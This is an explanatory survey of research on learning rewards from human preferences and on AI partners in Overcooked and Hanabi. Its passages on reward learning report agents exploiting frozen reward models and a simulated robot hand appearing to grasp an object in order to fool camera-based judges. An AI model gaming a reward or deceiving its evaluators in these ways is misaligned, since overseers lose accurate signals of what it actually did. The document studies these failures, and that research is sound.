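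| House | 12 minutes | 1.11 | −0.42 | 2.28 and 2.34 | 44% |

The winning team, GoUp, averaged 0.73 over the four tasks, while the two experts, both organisers, averaged 2.17 and 2.43. These scores compare GoUp with skilled players, not with people in general. In 2021, too, even the best agents found caves far less often than people did (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Both years' results reflect the conditions of the time. In 2022, for example, the organisers allowed the finalists four days of training on a single graphics card.

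The winners in both years relied heavily on knowledge that people had written down. In 2021 the team KAIROS trained a classifier on about 82,000 hand-labelled images to recognise features such as caves and animals, and used hand-written rules to decide what the agent should do next. In 2022 GoUp wrote scripts for putting up pillars, walls and doors. KAIROS changed its method that year, and it and one other team tried to learn a reward function from human preferences. Both scored slightly below the cloned baseline. KAIROS still won a research prize, because the organisers' aim was to encourage learning from human feedback. The leaderboard rewarded any agent that did the tasks well, however it was built, so the competition itself was open to specification gaming.

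### Fitting a reward function to human choices

Most current work on learning rewards from comparisons builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Its method suits tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward function seems hard to write.

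The agent begins by acting more or less at random, and the software cuts short clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person sees two clips side by side and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. A neural network, the reward model, then assigns a number *r* to each moment in a clip. Adding up these numbers gives totals *R*(A) and *R*(B) for the two clips. The method assumes that the person prefers clip A with probability

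P(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to derive scores from paired comparisons. If A's total is 2 and B's is 1, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same answer.

Training fits the network's predictions to the choices people made. For each pair, the error is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the clip the person chose. In the example, the error is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. For a tie, the method averages the two. An algorithm changes the network's parameters a little at a time to reduce the total error over all pairs.

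Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the reward that the model predicts. As the agent's behaviour changes, the software takes new clips of it for people to compare, and the reward model learns from both the new choices and the old ones. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience, and the experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, so the model never gives either clip a probability below 5 percent. Without that floor, a single mistaken choice can distort the model badly. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the wrong clip, the error is 10 without the floor and about 3 with it.

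A reward model can predict preferences well and still be of little use for training an agent. In the 2021 BASALT competition, the team NotYourRL ran out of time to collect human judgements, so it generated preference labels by rule. The rule ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The resulting model picked the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time in all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad examples may have been easy to tell apart without revealing much about the task. For example, a model could separate them by learning that experts don't walk into walls, without learning anything about waterfalls.

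### Human error and new loopholes

One objection is that learning the objective from people only replaces one flawed objective with another. People misjudge clips, a model trained on their judgements reproduces their errors, and an agent can exploit the model just as the boat exploited the score.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) provides good evidence for both parts of the objection. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games from demonstrations and comparisons, hiding the score from the agents and using it only to check the results. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on human judgements played clearly worse than agents trained on judgements computed from the score. Annotators tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, perhaps to encourage exploration,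 but the reward model trained on their judgements left the agent repeating fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score does not do. Whether that was an error is debatable, since most players try to avoid dying.

Ibarz and colleagues froze trained reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch to test whether the agents would exploit the models' errors. In three games, the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed.

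In the same experiments, however, when people kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark down an exploit once it became common, and the researchers found no lasting exploitation. Unlike pure imitation, a learned reward also doesn't limit an agent to its teachers' level. The method beat imitation in seven of the nine games, and the agents played better than people in Pong and Enduro. In Enduro, where the demonstrations were poor, agents that learned from preferences alone did better than agents that also had the demonstrations.

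The reply is convincing for Atari, but it depends on the judge being able to see what is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand from the 2017 experiments that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the behavior. Very short clips can also hide a problem, because in two seconds of video a boat circling a lagoon looks much like any other boat hitting a target. The Atari researchers could also check every agent against the real score, but tasks like those in BASALT have no such score.

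More recent work tries to get more training from the same amount of human judgement. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback in real time while agents played bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The agents then trained for another 15 to 50 minutes on reward models learned from this feedback, with no one watching. This saves human time, but it removes the person at the stage where the Atari agents found their loopholes. The study also compares agents taught by all 50 evaluators with agents taught by the 15 who scored best on cognitive tests, which is a useful check on human error.

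Another approach keeps the written reward and adds the learned one to it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's reward at each step is

*r* = *r*(environment) + *λ* × *r*(human),

where *r*(human) is the model's prediction of how a person would rate the step and *λ* sets how much that counts. The reason for combining them is that people may prefer a safe action to the one that scores best.

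In the invented boat race, suppose the human model gives −1 for each circle in the lagoon and 0 for everything else. With *λ* = 50, the circling boat loses 400 of its 2,700 points, and the remaining 2,300 still beats the 2,000 for finishing. With *λ* = 100, it ends with 1,900, so finishing scores higher. The learned judgement is correct in both cases, but whether it changes the best strategy depends on *λ*, a part of the objective that someone still sets by hand.

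### Inferring ethical preferences from play

Comparing clips works when people know what they want once they see it. In *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southampton argue that questionnaires measure ethical preferences badly, because people are not fully aware of these preferences and their answers may be biased. They built a game in which the player flies a rescue drone over a city and puts out fires.

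The player meets three kinds of dilemma, each tied to a school of ethics. In the utilitarian dilemma, two buildings burn at once, one with many people inside and the other with few. In the virtue dilemma, people are in a place that is dangerous for the drone, such as a fireworks store, and sending the drone in shows bravery. In the dilemma for deontology, the ethics of rules and duties, the fire is in a restricted area, such as an airport, and the player must decide whether to enter. At the end, the game estimates how closely the player's choices fit each school and shows the player the result.

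Deshmukh and colleagues presented the game as a conference demonstration and report no participants or findings. They planned to test it with real users and compare it with questionnaires. CCAIS's *Ethical Alignment of AI Systems* (2025), the project's web page, links to a playable version but lists no user study. It is still a hypothesis that playing this game reveals ethical preferences more accurately than answering questions does.

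Testing it will be difficult because the same choice can have several motives. A player who keeps the drone out of the fireworks store may lack courage, or may have a utilitarian reason, such as saving the drone for the next fire. Nobody's life is actually at risk, and a player who flies into the airport may assume that trespassing in a game has no consequences.

A profile of this kind also isn't yet an objective that a drone could follow. A player's leaning towards utilitarianism doesn't determine how many lives would justify losing the drone. Designers could get closer by varying the number of people in danger and finding when each player changes their mind, much as Seater used random prices to measure what a drone camera was worth to a soldier's mission. They would then have to combine many users' preferences and make sure that the system acts on them, which the Southampton project lists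 as two separate problems.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), by a different group, tested a similar idea with real participants. People played a role-playing game about privacy and a few days later answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code. The researchers gave a language model a record of each person's play and asked it to predict the answers. One version of the model also had anthropological material to help it interpret the record. Because the researchers treated the participants' own answers as the truth, the test can measure how well play predicts what people say about themselves. It cannot show whether play is the better guide when the two disagree, which is the advantage the Southampton researchers hope for.

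## Overcooked: training an AI partner with and without human data

In a cooperative game, an AI system can have the right objective and still be a poor partner, because the result also depends on what the other player does. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which concluded that an AI system works better with people if it has practised with a model of human play. Others have since trained good partners without human data, and researchers still disagree about whether it is needed.

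### The kitchen

Two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. At each step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with the square ahead, for example by taking an onion or putting it in the pot. The cooks can't send messages, so each has to infer the other's plans from their movements.

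Carroll and colleagues used five layouts, which make different kinds of coordination difficult.

| Layout | Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | Staying out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two areas, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving | Dividing the work to suit each cook's position |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Going round in the same direction |
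| Forced Coordination | One cook can reach the onions and dishes, the other the pots and the serving area | Neither cook can make a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long counter | Realising that it is quicker to pass onions across the counter than to carry them round |

### An opponent's mistakes and a partner's mistakes

In competitive games such as Go, agents trained by self-play have beaten human experts. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why self-play can fail in a cooperative game. In each tree, the AI chooses left or right, and then the person does.

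In the competitive tree, the person tries to minimize the AI's payoff. The AI plans for the worst case and goes right, expecting a perfect player to then go left and leave it with 3. If the person goes right by mistake, the AI gets 7. When the AI wrongly assumes a perfect opponent, it may miss chances to exploit a weak one, but it never gets less than it planned for.

In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. The AI goes left because the best outcome, 8, is on that side and a perfect partner would choose it. If the person goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

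Whether going left was a good choice depends on how likely that mistake was. Suppose going right would have earned 4 whatever the person did. If the person finds the 8 with probability *p*, going left earns 8*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 7*p* on average, which is more than 4 only if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. An agent that has practised only with skilled copies of itself acts as if *p* were 1. To do better, it needs some experience with partners who make mistakes, and human data is one source of that experience.

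### Practising with a model of people

To collect human data, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online. They discarded incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone, so the "typical" behaviour in the recordings is that of reasonably competent pairs. Between 12 and 17 games per layout remained, each about 1,200 steps long.

For each layout, the researchers split the games at random into two halves and used behaviour cloning to train a model of human play on each half. One model served as a practice partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Because the models were separate, an agent could not score well in the tests merely by learning the quirks of its practice partner.

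The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in the same place. Most clones paired with themselves played about as well as an average person on three layouts, but much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Carroll and colleagues compared several ways of producing a partner:

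- In self-play, the agent practised with copies of itself.
- In population-based training, three agents practised with one another, and an altered copy of the best one regularly replaced the worst.
- For imitation, the researchers simply used the practice clone as the player.
- The "human-aware" agent learned by trial and error, with the practice clone as its partner.

The researchers also trained a reference agent with the test proxy itself to estimate the highest realistic score with that partner. Agents that trained with a clone from the beginning tended to leave the work to the clone. On every layout except Forced Coordination, they therefore started the human-aware agent in self-play and gradually switched to the clone.

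Agents trained through self-play and population-based training scored very well with partners trained the same way, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even plain imitation. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the reference agent's score. The proxy's mistakes can't explain the poor results of self-play, since the reference agent had the same partner and scored far higher.

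A human model can also hurt performance. On two layouts, the researchers tested a planning program that calculated its moves from a model of its partner. The program did well when that model was an exact copy of the test proxy, but when it was the practice clone, the program often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. All the players in this test chose their moves without randomness, which made such loops more likely.

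### Weaker results with real people

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each person with only one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two on three layouts and about the same as the better of them on the remaining two. In some cases, people scored higher with it than people did with each other. Across all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant, with *p* = .01 against self-play. If the agents were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times.

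That analysis leaves out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people got in the agent's way or just watched it, apparently to find out how it would react. With all the games included, the advantage over population-based training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (*p* = .06). Leaving out the obstructive games makes sense for measuring how well two willing partners cooperate. But people who know they are playing with an AI may typically test its limits, and they would probably do the same with a household robot.

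Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agents differed less with real people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving area, even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to stand elsewhere. The clone used as a proxy for people cannot learn during a game, so tests with it may exaggerate how much an agent gains from training with human data.

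The researchers considered another explanation for their results. A clone moves more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with a clone exposes an agent to more situations, and this variety might help even if the clone did not resemble a person. They thought this unlikely, but they proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchen layouts, because the agent might then have to learn habits so general that self-play would be enough. Much of the later work varies the training partners or the layouts.

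### Partners of varied skill

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner never met in training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, approached it with a method called fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents started from different random settings, so they could develop different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise around the ring. The researchers kept three versions of each: the untrained beginner, the agent when it had reached half its final score, and the finished expert. They then trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with all 96 partners. These partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

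The new agent did much better for having practised with beginners and half-trained partners as well as experts. With a human proxy, its team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had practised only with experts. With an untrained partner, the team delivered 8.6 soups, compared with 1.0. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

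Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent, which was trained without human data, delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model cloned from human play. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though only narrowly over the agent trained with the clone (*p* = 0.047). On layouts with two pots, it used both almost equally, much as people did, while the other agents, including the one trained with the clone, strongly favoured one pot.

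This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people in this game without human data. It is weaker evidence that human data has no value, because the comparison favoured the new method. Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per layout, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them to train the clone that the rival agent practised with. The rival agent had only this one partner, trained on little data, while the new agent had 96 different partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work even better.

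In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to generate practice partners from simulated players, then adjusted it with a limited amount of human data.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) also uses simulated partners. Its method, CoMeDi, pushes them towards different conventions by rewarding them for scoring badly with one another, instead of relying on random starts. It also includes a safeguard against deliberate sabotage. In the user study, people who played with an expert human averaged 3.25, and only the CoMeDi agent helped people beat that average (*p* = 0.045).

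### Partners who want something else

All the partners in fictitious co-play, whatever their skill, learned to maximise the game's score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that a person may want something else. They designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato, which accepts soups made of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is the better way to earn points, and every partner trained by fictitious co-play made only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners may add an onion and ruin it.

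Yu and colleagues therefore gave some practice partners a hidden reward of their own:

*R*(hidden) = *w*₁ × *φ*₁ + *w*₂ × *φ*₂ + … ,

where each *φ* records whether a certain event has happened, such as someone picking up an onion, and each *w* is the weight that the partner attaches to that event. With a weight of −10 for onions and +5 for tomatoes, for example, a partner will learn to avoid onions. The researchers drew the weights at random, trained a partner for each set, and discarded partners that behaved too much alike. The final pool of 36 was half partners with hidden rewards and half partners that wanted only the game's points. The new agent practised with all of them, while its own reward remained the game score.

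Yu and colleagues prove that every strategy that does not adapt to the other player has some hidden reward that can account for it. In practice, the method covers only preferences about events that the designers included, so they still have to guess what people might care about.

The table compares their agent's average scores with the best result from three earlier methods, one of which was fictitious co-play.

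| Partner | Kitchen | Best earlier method | Trained with hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | Asymmetric Advantages | 291.7 | 300.3 |
| Cloned human | Counter Circuit | 108.8 | 107.4 |
| Script that only adds tomatoes | Distant Tomato | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Script that adds tomatoes and delivers | Distant Tomato | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Real people who preferred onions | Distant Tomato | 343.7 | 340.3 |
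| Real people | Many Orders | 323.5 | 382.5 |

The new method makes almost no difference when the partner is a model trained to imitate people, but it raises the score more than tenfold when the partner is scripted to focus on tomatoes. Yu and colleagues explain that the imitation models reproduce only a narrow range of how people play, so testing with them alone would have missed most of the benefit. However, the scripted partners are also artificial, and the researchers built Distant Tomato to expose the weakness that the new method addresses.

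The results with real people are more persuasive, though the groups were small. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness. They clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden preferences. When they then played for a high score, only this agent ever correctly added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot in Distant Tomato. It also gave up few points when people made onion soup, as the table shows.

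The tomato example shows how alignment can differ from performance. An agent that helps a person make tomato soup does what the person wants, but it may earn fewer points than one that persuades or forces them to make onion soup. Yu and colleagues therefore use people's feedback, rather than the score, as their fundamental measure.

### Varied kitchens

Most of these researchers tested each agent in the kitchen where it had trained. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested single-kitchen agents in 100 kitchens they had not seen. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored zero in every one, as did agents trained by E3T, the strongest single-kitchen method at the time. E3T adds random moves to the practice partner's play and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. Jha and colleagues think such agents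 memorise sequences like "go to the third square from the left and interact" without learning how to make soup in general.

The researchers' own method uses plain self-play but changes the kitchen for every game. Software takes the walls from one of the five original layouts, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas at random, and checks that the cooks can still make soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They excluded the five original kitchens from training so that these would be new to the agent. The kitchens vary less than the number suggests, because each uses one of the same five wall plans.

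An agent that practises only with itself is less likely to develop private conventions if the kitchen layout keeps changing, because a rule such as "always use the top pot" is useless when the pots move. Jha and colleagues tested this idea in a toy game in which two players must reach different target squares. Agents trained by self-play on one fixed board settled on who would go up and who would go down, and failed when paired with agents that had settled on the opposite. Agents trained on changing boards reached 0.931 of the maximum reward with unfamiliar partners, close to the 0.955 possible with perfect play.

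In Overcooked, 80 people played with several agents on Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent trained across kitchens scored significantly higher than the fictitious co-play agent, even though only the latter had practised on those layouts. It scored lower than E3T, which had also practised on them. Yet people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it lost points because it gave way to people and followed their lead even when their strategy was poor. Scores and ratings differ in a similar way in the card game Hanabi.

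The first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners failed. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's erratic partners to their own method, the average score on the five original layouts fell from about 131 to 28. The agent's training reward was half as high after the same amount of practice, possibly because so much variety requires a larger network or longer training.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

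Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) successfully combined varied partners with varied kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. To compare their goal with those of the earlier methods, let *c* be the agent in training, *p* its partner and *m* the kitchen, and let *S*(*c*, *p*; *m*) be the pair's expected score in that kitchen.

- Self-play in one kitchen maximises *S*(*c*, *c*; *m*).
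- Fictitious co-play maximises the average of *S*(*c*, *p*; *m*) over many partners *p*, with *m* fixed.
- Jha and colleagues maximise the average of *S*(*c*, *c*; *m*) over many kitchens *m*.
- Zhang and colleagues maximise the average over both partners and kitchens:

*J*(*c*) = E[*S*(*c*, *p*; *m*)], with *p* drawn from a set of partners *P* and *m* from a set of kitchens *M*.

E stands for the average over the random draws. The researchers built *P* by training six agents through self-play across many kitchens and keeping an early, a middle and a late version of each.

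They also gave the agent a second task, which was to predict the next state of the game. The full objective is

*J*(*c*) − *λ* × *L*,

where *λ* sets how much prediction counts and *L* is the average prediction error. As in the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, the error is −ln of a probability, here the one that the agent gave to the state that actually came next. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so an agent that predicts it well must have learned something about the partner. Without this second task, scores between independently trained agents fell clearly.

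Zhang and colleagues found signs that the agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation on Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the top pot contains two onions, and the nearer, right-hand pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot, which the partner can be relied on to fill. With a less trained partner, it tends to complete the soup in the top pot itself. The researchers could also estimate a human partner's skill from the agent's internal activity, and the estimates loosely matched people's own reports of their experience with the game.

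The researchers tested the agent with 73 participants, each assigned to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with the new agent and one with each of five others, in random order. The five others came from fictitious co-play, CoMeDi, two further methods based on varied partners or on identifying the partner, and the varied-kitchen method of Jha and colleagues. On average, the new agent scored significantly higher with people than each of the other agents did. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way.

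This strongly supports combining the two kinds of variety, especially since the new agent had never trained on the test layouts and four of the other five agents had. It doesn't settle the dispute over human data, because none of the six agents had learned from any. The study also left out E3T, which had scored higher than the varied-kitchen agent when paired with people in the 2025 experiment.

It is also unclear whether the partners' variety explains the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each partner pool acted in the same situation. Their pool scored 0.299 on average, about the same as the pool for fictitious co-play (0.309) and well below CoMeDi's (0.429). Practising in many kitchens and learning to predict the next state probably account for much of the gain.

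### The same agent at a different speed

An agent's good moves may not help if it makes them at the wrong pace. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) changed only the speed of an agent they had trained by self-play. In one study, it acted in every frame of the game. In another, it waited between actions for intervals taken from recordings of human players. After exclusions, 91 people had played with the fast agent and 85 with the slowed one, for 20 games each. Another 62 pairs of people played without an AI.

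People contributed more than the fast agent at every stage of the cooking, and these mixed teams delivered fewer soups than pairs of people or pairs of agents. When the agent was slowed, it concentrated on onions while people concentrated on filling dishes and serving. A measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39, a fairly large effect of 0.73 standard deviations.

The effect on the team's output is harder to judge. Roessling and colleagues divided the mixed teams' average score by that of the better uniform team (pairs of people or pairs of agents). The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one. But slowing the agent also slowed the pairs of agents, so the two ratios have different denominators. For example, a hypothetical mixed team that delivered six soups in both studies would go from 0.13 to 0.75 if the best uniform team's average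 fell from 46 to 8. The researchers conclude that matching the speeds did not improve overall performance. Even with the slowed agent, mixed teams did worse than pairs of people.

The two speeds were also tested in separate studies, so differences between the groups of participants may have contributed to the change in teamwork. The agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, not with any as slow as a human. Roessling and colleagues propose training agents with partners of many speeds, which might let a fast agent work well with people without being slowed down.

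A smaller demonstration in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* also found a change in teamwork that the score did not reflect. In Cramped Room, 23 people each played 20 games with a self-play agent. Scores stayed about the same, but the people gradually delivered a larger share of the soups. The agent could do most of the task alone, which may have hidden any improvement in the people's play. Eighteen pairs of people, who had to work out a joint strategy from scratch, improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez present their demonstration as a proof of concept for their software, not as a definitive psychological experiment.

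### A narrow base of evidence

Much of the evidence about "human" partners comes from clones, which are models trained to imitate the recorded play of very few people. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still built their human proxies from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues had published in 2019. For each layout, the proxy used in testing was trained on three to five games. Such a proxy can help rule out bad agents with little effort, but small differences between agents' scores with it are weak evidence of how they would do with people.

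Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. On Asymmetric Advantages, the best published score with a cloned human was 141 before Yu and colleagues trained their own version of fictitious co-play, which scored 283. Their new method scored only about 17 points higher than that. Implementation and training can evidently affect scores much more than the choice between two methods, so comparisons are most reliable when one team trained all the agents under similar conditions.

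In the experiments with people, participants typically spent about half an hour on the game and only a minute or so at a time with any one agent, which is too little to show how a partnership develops over weeks. Strouse and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each dish served, and Roessling and colleagues paid twenty. These payments give people a reason to want what the game rewards, so any conflict between the score and their own wishes is less likely to appear.

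Zhang and colleagues report more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all of which vary the partner but keep the kitchen fixed. With so much work on a handful of layouts, researchers may unknowingly select methods that suit those layouts. The zero scores in new kitchens show that this is a real danger, since an agent can seem good at cooperation in the standard test and still be unable to make a single soup after someone moves the pots.

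Finally, both cooks can always see the whole kitchen, whereas real teammates often know different things. Zhang and colleagues point to a newer version of the game that hides some information from the players. Jha and colleagues have tested limited visibility only in their toy game, by letting each agent see just the squares around it. Agents trained on changing boards scored 0.74 with unfamiliar partners on new boards when their view was limited this way, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 when they could see everything.

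## Hanabi: when the score and the human teammate disagree

People who tried several Overcooked agents did not always prefer the one that scored highest. Researchers have studied this difference between score and preference most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to work out what their teammates mean.

### The game and its conventions

Two to five players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so everyone sees every hand but their own. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5, which makes 50 cards in all. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

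- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if it doesn't fit on a pile
- discard a card, which earns back a hint
- spend one of the team's eight hints to point out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand.

Players may not communicate in any other way. The score is the number of cards on the piles, up to 25. Under the stricter scoring rule, a team that loses its third life gets zero.

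Hints are scarce, so players give them extra meanings. Suppose the red pile stands at 1, and Ann tells Ben that the second of his five cards is red and the others are not. Ben can see no red card except the one on the pile, so his card could be any of the other nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can be played, so if the hint has only its literal meaning, playing the card fails with probability 7/9, about 78 percent.

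A person in Ben's place would probably play the red card anyway. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, observes that people who single out one card mostly do so because it is playable. An agent that has trained with copies of itself may respond differently. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, mention learned agents that use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. Such an agent would keep the red card and discard its fifth. If that is the green 5, the team can no longer finish the green pile. Either convention works well when both players share it.

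In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much these extra meanings matter. For every card played, they calculated the probability of failure from the literal hints and the visible cards, as in Ben's case, and compared the average with the share of plays that failed. They proved that the two figures should match over many games if a partner's choices carried only literal information.

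| Who played the cards | Failures expected from literal hints | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% |

The human pairs came from hanab.live, an online platform whose community publishes and teaches its conventions (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, 2026). Casual players probably rely on conventions less. The programs mostly played cards that were certain to fit, so any difference could only be small.

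Agents develop conventions in self-play that outsiders have not been taught. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reported that learned agents failed to collaborate at all with unknown teammates. In results collected by Siu and colleagues, one later agent averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 3.0 with unfamiliar agents.

### SmartBot and Other-Play

Other-Play is a training method meant to prevent such private conventions. It uses the fact that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable: if red and blue swap places throughout, the game stays the same. Two copies in self-play might settle on a rule that a red hint means "play your first card" and a blue hint means "play your second", while another pair might learn the reverse. Other-Play therefore has the agent practise with a copy of itself whose colours the software has relabelled at random. Let *π*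 be the agent's strategy, *φ*(*π*) the same strategy with relabelled colours, and *V* the expected score of a pair. Instead of the self-play score *V*(*π*, *π*), Other-Play maximises

E[*V*(*π*, *φ*(*π*))], with *φ* drawn at random.

Under Other-Play, a rule that depends on a particular colour earns little reward. The method worked well between machines. Its agents averaged 24.1 points when paired with themselves and 22.5 with unfamiliar agents.

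Siu and colleagues, most of them at Lincoln Laboratory, expected people to score higher with an Other-Play agent than with SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules that follows common human conventions. They also expected people to prefer the Other-Play agent. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other, and about half played with SmartBot first. The study was single-blind, so participants did not know which agent they were playing with. They rated their partner after each game and compared the two agents at the end.

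Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (*p* = 0.709), but participants comparing the two significantly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill. They were divided on an eighth question, about mental workload. Some found Other-Play less demanding because they had stopped trying to work with it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

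The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced were especially critical of Other-Play, while the 10 less experienced players rated the two agents similarly. Experienced players have more conventions to rely on, so they may be at a greater disadvantage when a partner ignores those conventions.

The study had only 29 participants and used a different shuffle in each game, so it could have missed a modest difference in score. It also compared only one rule-based agent with one learned agent, which is too few to judge either type in general.

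People found Other-Play hard to understand even though its training was supposed to remove private conventions. One possible reason is that relabelling colours removes only rules that treat colours differently. "Any colour hint means discard your fifth card" treats them all alike, so it can survive. Siu and colleagues add that the method assumes a partner trained for the same purpose. Human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards.

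### Predicting which agents people will like

In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues looked for properties of an agent that would predict how people rate it and that researchers could measure without people. They collected publicly available agents and had every pair play 125 games. From these games, they calculated scores, statistics about the agents' actions and the frequency of obvious mistakes.

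They then chose eight agents, including one that moved at random, and recruited 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated each partner on teamwork, trust and predictability. The first game with each agent was practice. The researchers summed these answers into a teamwork rating of up to 35 points. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with this rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

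| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the games with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Dependence of each move on the partner's last move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card despite knowing it was playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

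In a straight-line fit, the final score accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), or 4 percent without the random agent. This is surprisingly little, since the researchers paid participants a dollar for each point of their average score.

"Variety of actions" is the entropy −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of an agent's moves of a given kind. It is zero for an agent that always makes the same kind of move and about 3.0 for one that uses all 20 possible moves equally often. The researchers fitted a curve for the dependence on a partner's last move because people rated agents in the middle of the range highest.

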